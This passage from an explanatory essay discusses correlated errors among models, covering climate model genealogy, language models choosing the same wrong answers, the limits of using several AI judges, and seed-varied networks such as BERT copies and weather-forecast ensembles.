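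Climate models are likely to share errors because many of them are related. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by the patterns of temperature and rainfall they produced. Models from the same institution were strongly similar, as were models that used versions of the same atmosphere code and successive versions of one model. Knutti and colleagues (2013), in a follow-up also called *Climate model genealogy*, found that most models in the next international comparison were closely tied to their predecessors and that ideas and code had passed between some of them. The newer models also agreed better with observations, so they may be similar partly because they are right about the same things. Kuma et al. (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, report that models depended more on one another in the comparison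 after that, partly because more of the runs came from the same models.

Family trees don't give the value of $\rho$ for a forecast of 2100. Estimating a correlation between errors requires knowing the errors, which scientists know only for the past. Two models that err independently about today's rainfall could both leave out a process that matters only in a much warmer climate.

### Shared mistakes in language models

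In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of the recorded errors as models improve.

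Shared mistakes matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges, which by the formula above makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test.

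Even the effective number can be too optimistic, because it is based only on correlations between pairs of models. If every model gets a question wrong, choosing among their answers cannot help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended tasks in mathematics, programming and science, such questions were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common as estimates based on pairwise correlations suggested. There were almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong.

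Choosing models from different developers seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both error rates are 25% and the correlation is 0.36, the probability that both are wrong is 13.0%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 11.1%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 20% reduces it to 9.8%. In the main comparison of classifiers that read the models' internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the rate of shared false answers only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate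 rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also describe a check that needs no answer key. The tester asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake, whichever claim is true. This is perhaps the nearest thing a language model has to a conservation law, since exactly one of the two claims is true under any conditions. As with conservation laws, a model can satisfy it and still be wrong. For the models' written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted, depending on the set-up. In the remaining cases, at least one model consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

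### Networks that differ only in their training seed

A developer can also compare several copies of one network, trained on the same data from different random seeds. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen did this with 100 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the standard test, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

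D'Amour and colleagues named the problem "underspecification" in 2020 and found it in image recognition, medical imaging and other fields. Many different networks fit the training data equally well, and the standard test cannot distinguish them because its data resemble the training data. Oreskes and colleagues described the same problem in groundwater models in 1994 and called it non-uniqueness.

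Developers have since used these differences. Alet and colleagues train several networks from different seeds and combine their forecasts, so that disagreement between the networks widens the range of predicted storms. This helps when the data are too limited to settle a question and networks from different seeds make different predictions, but it fails when the data lead every network to the same mistake. That happened with Hurricane Lee, for which networks from all five seeds predicted a storm far weaker than the real one.
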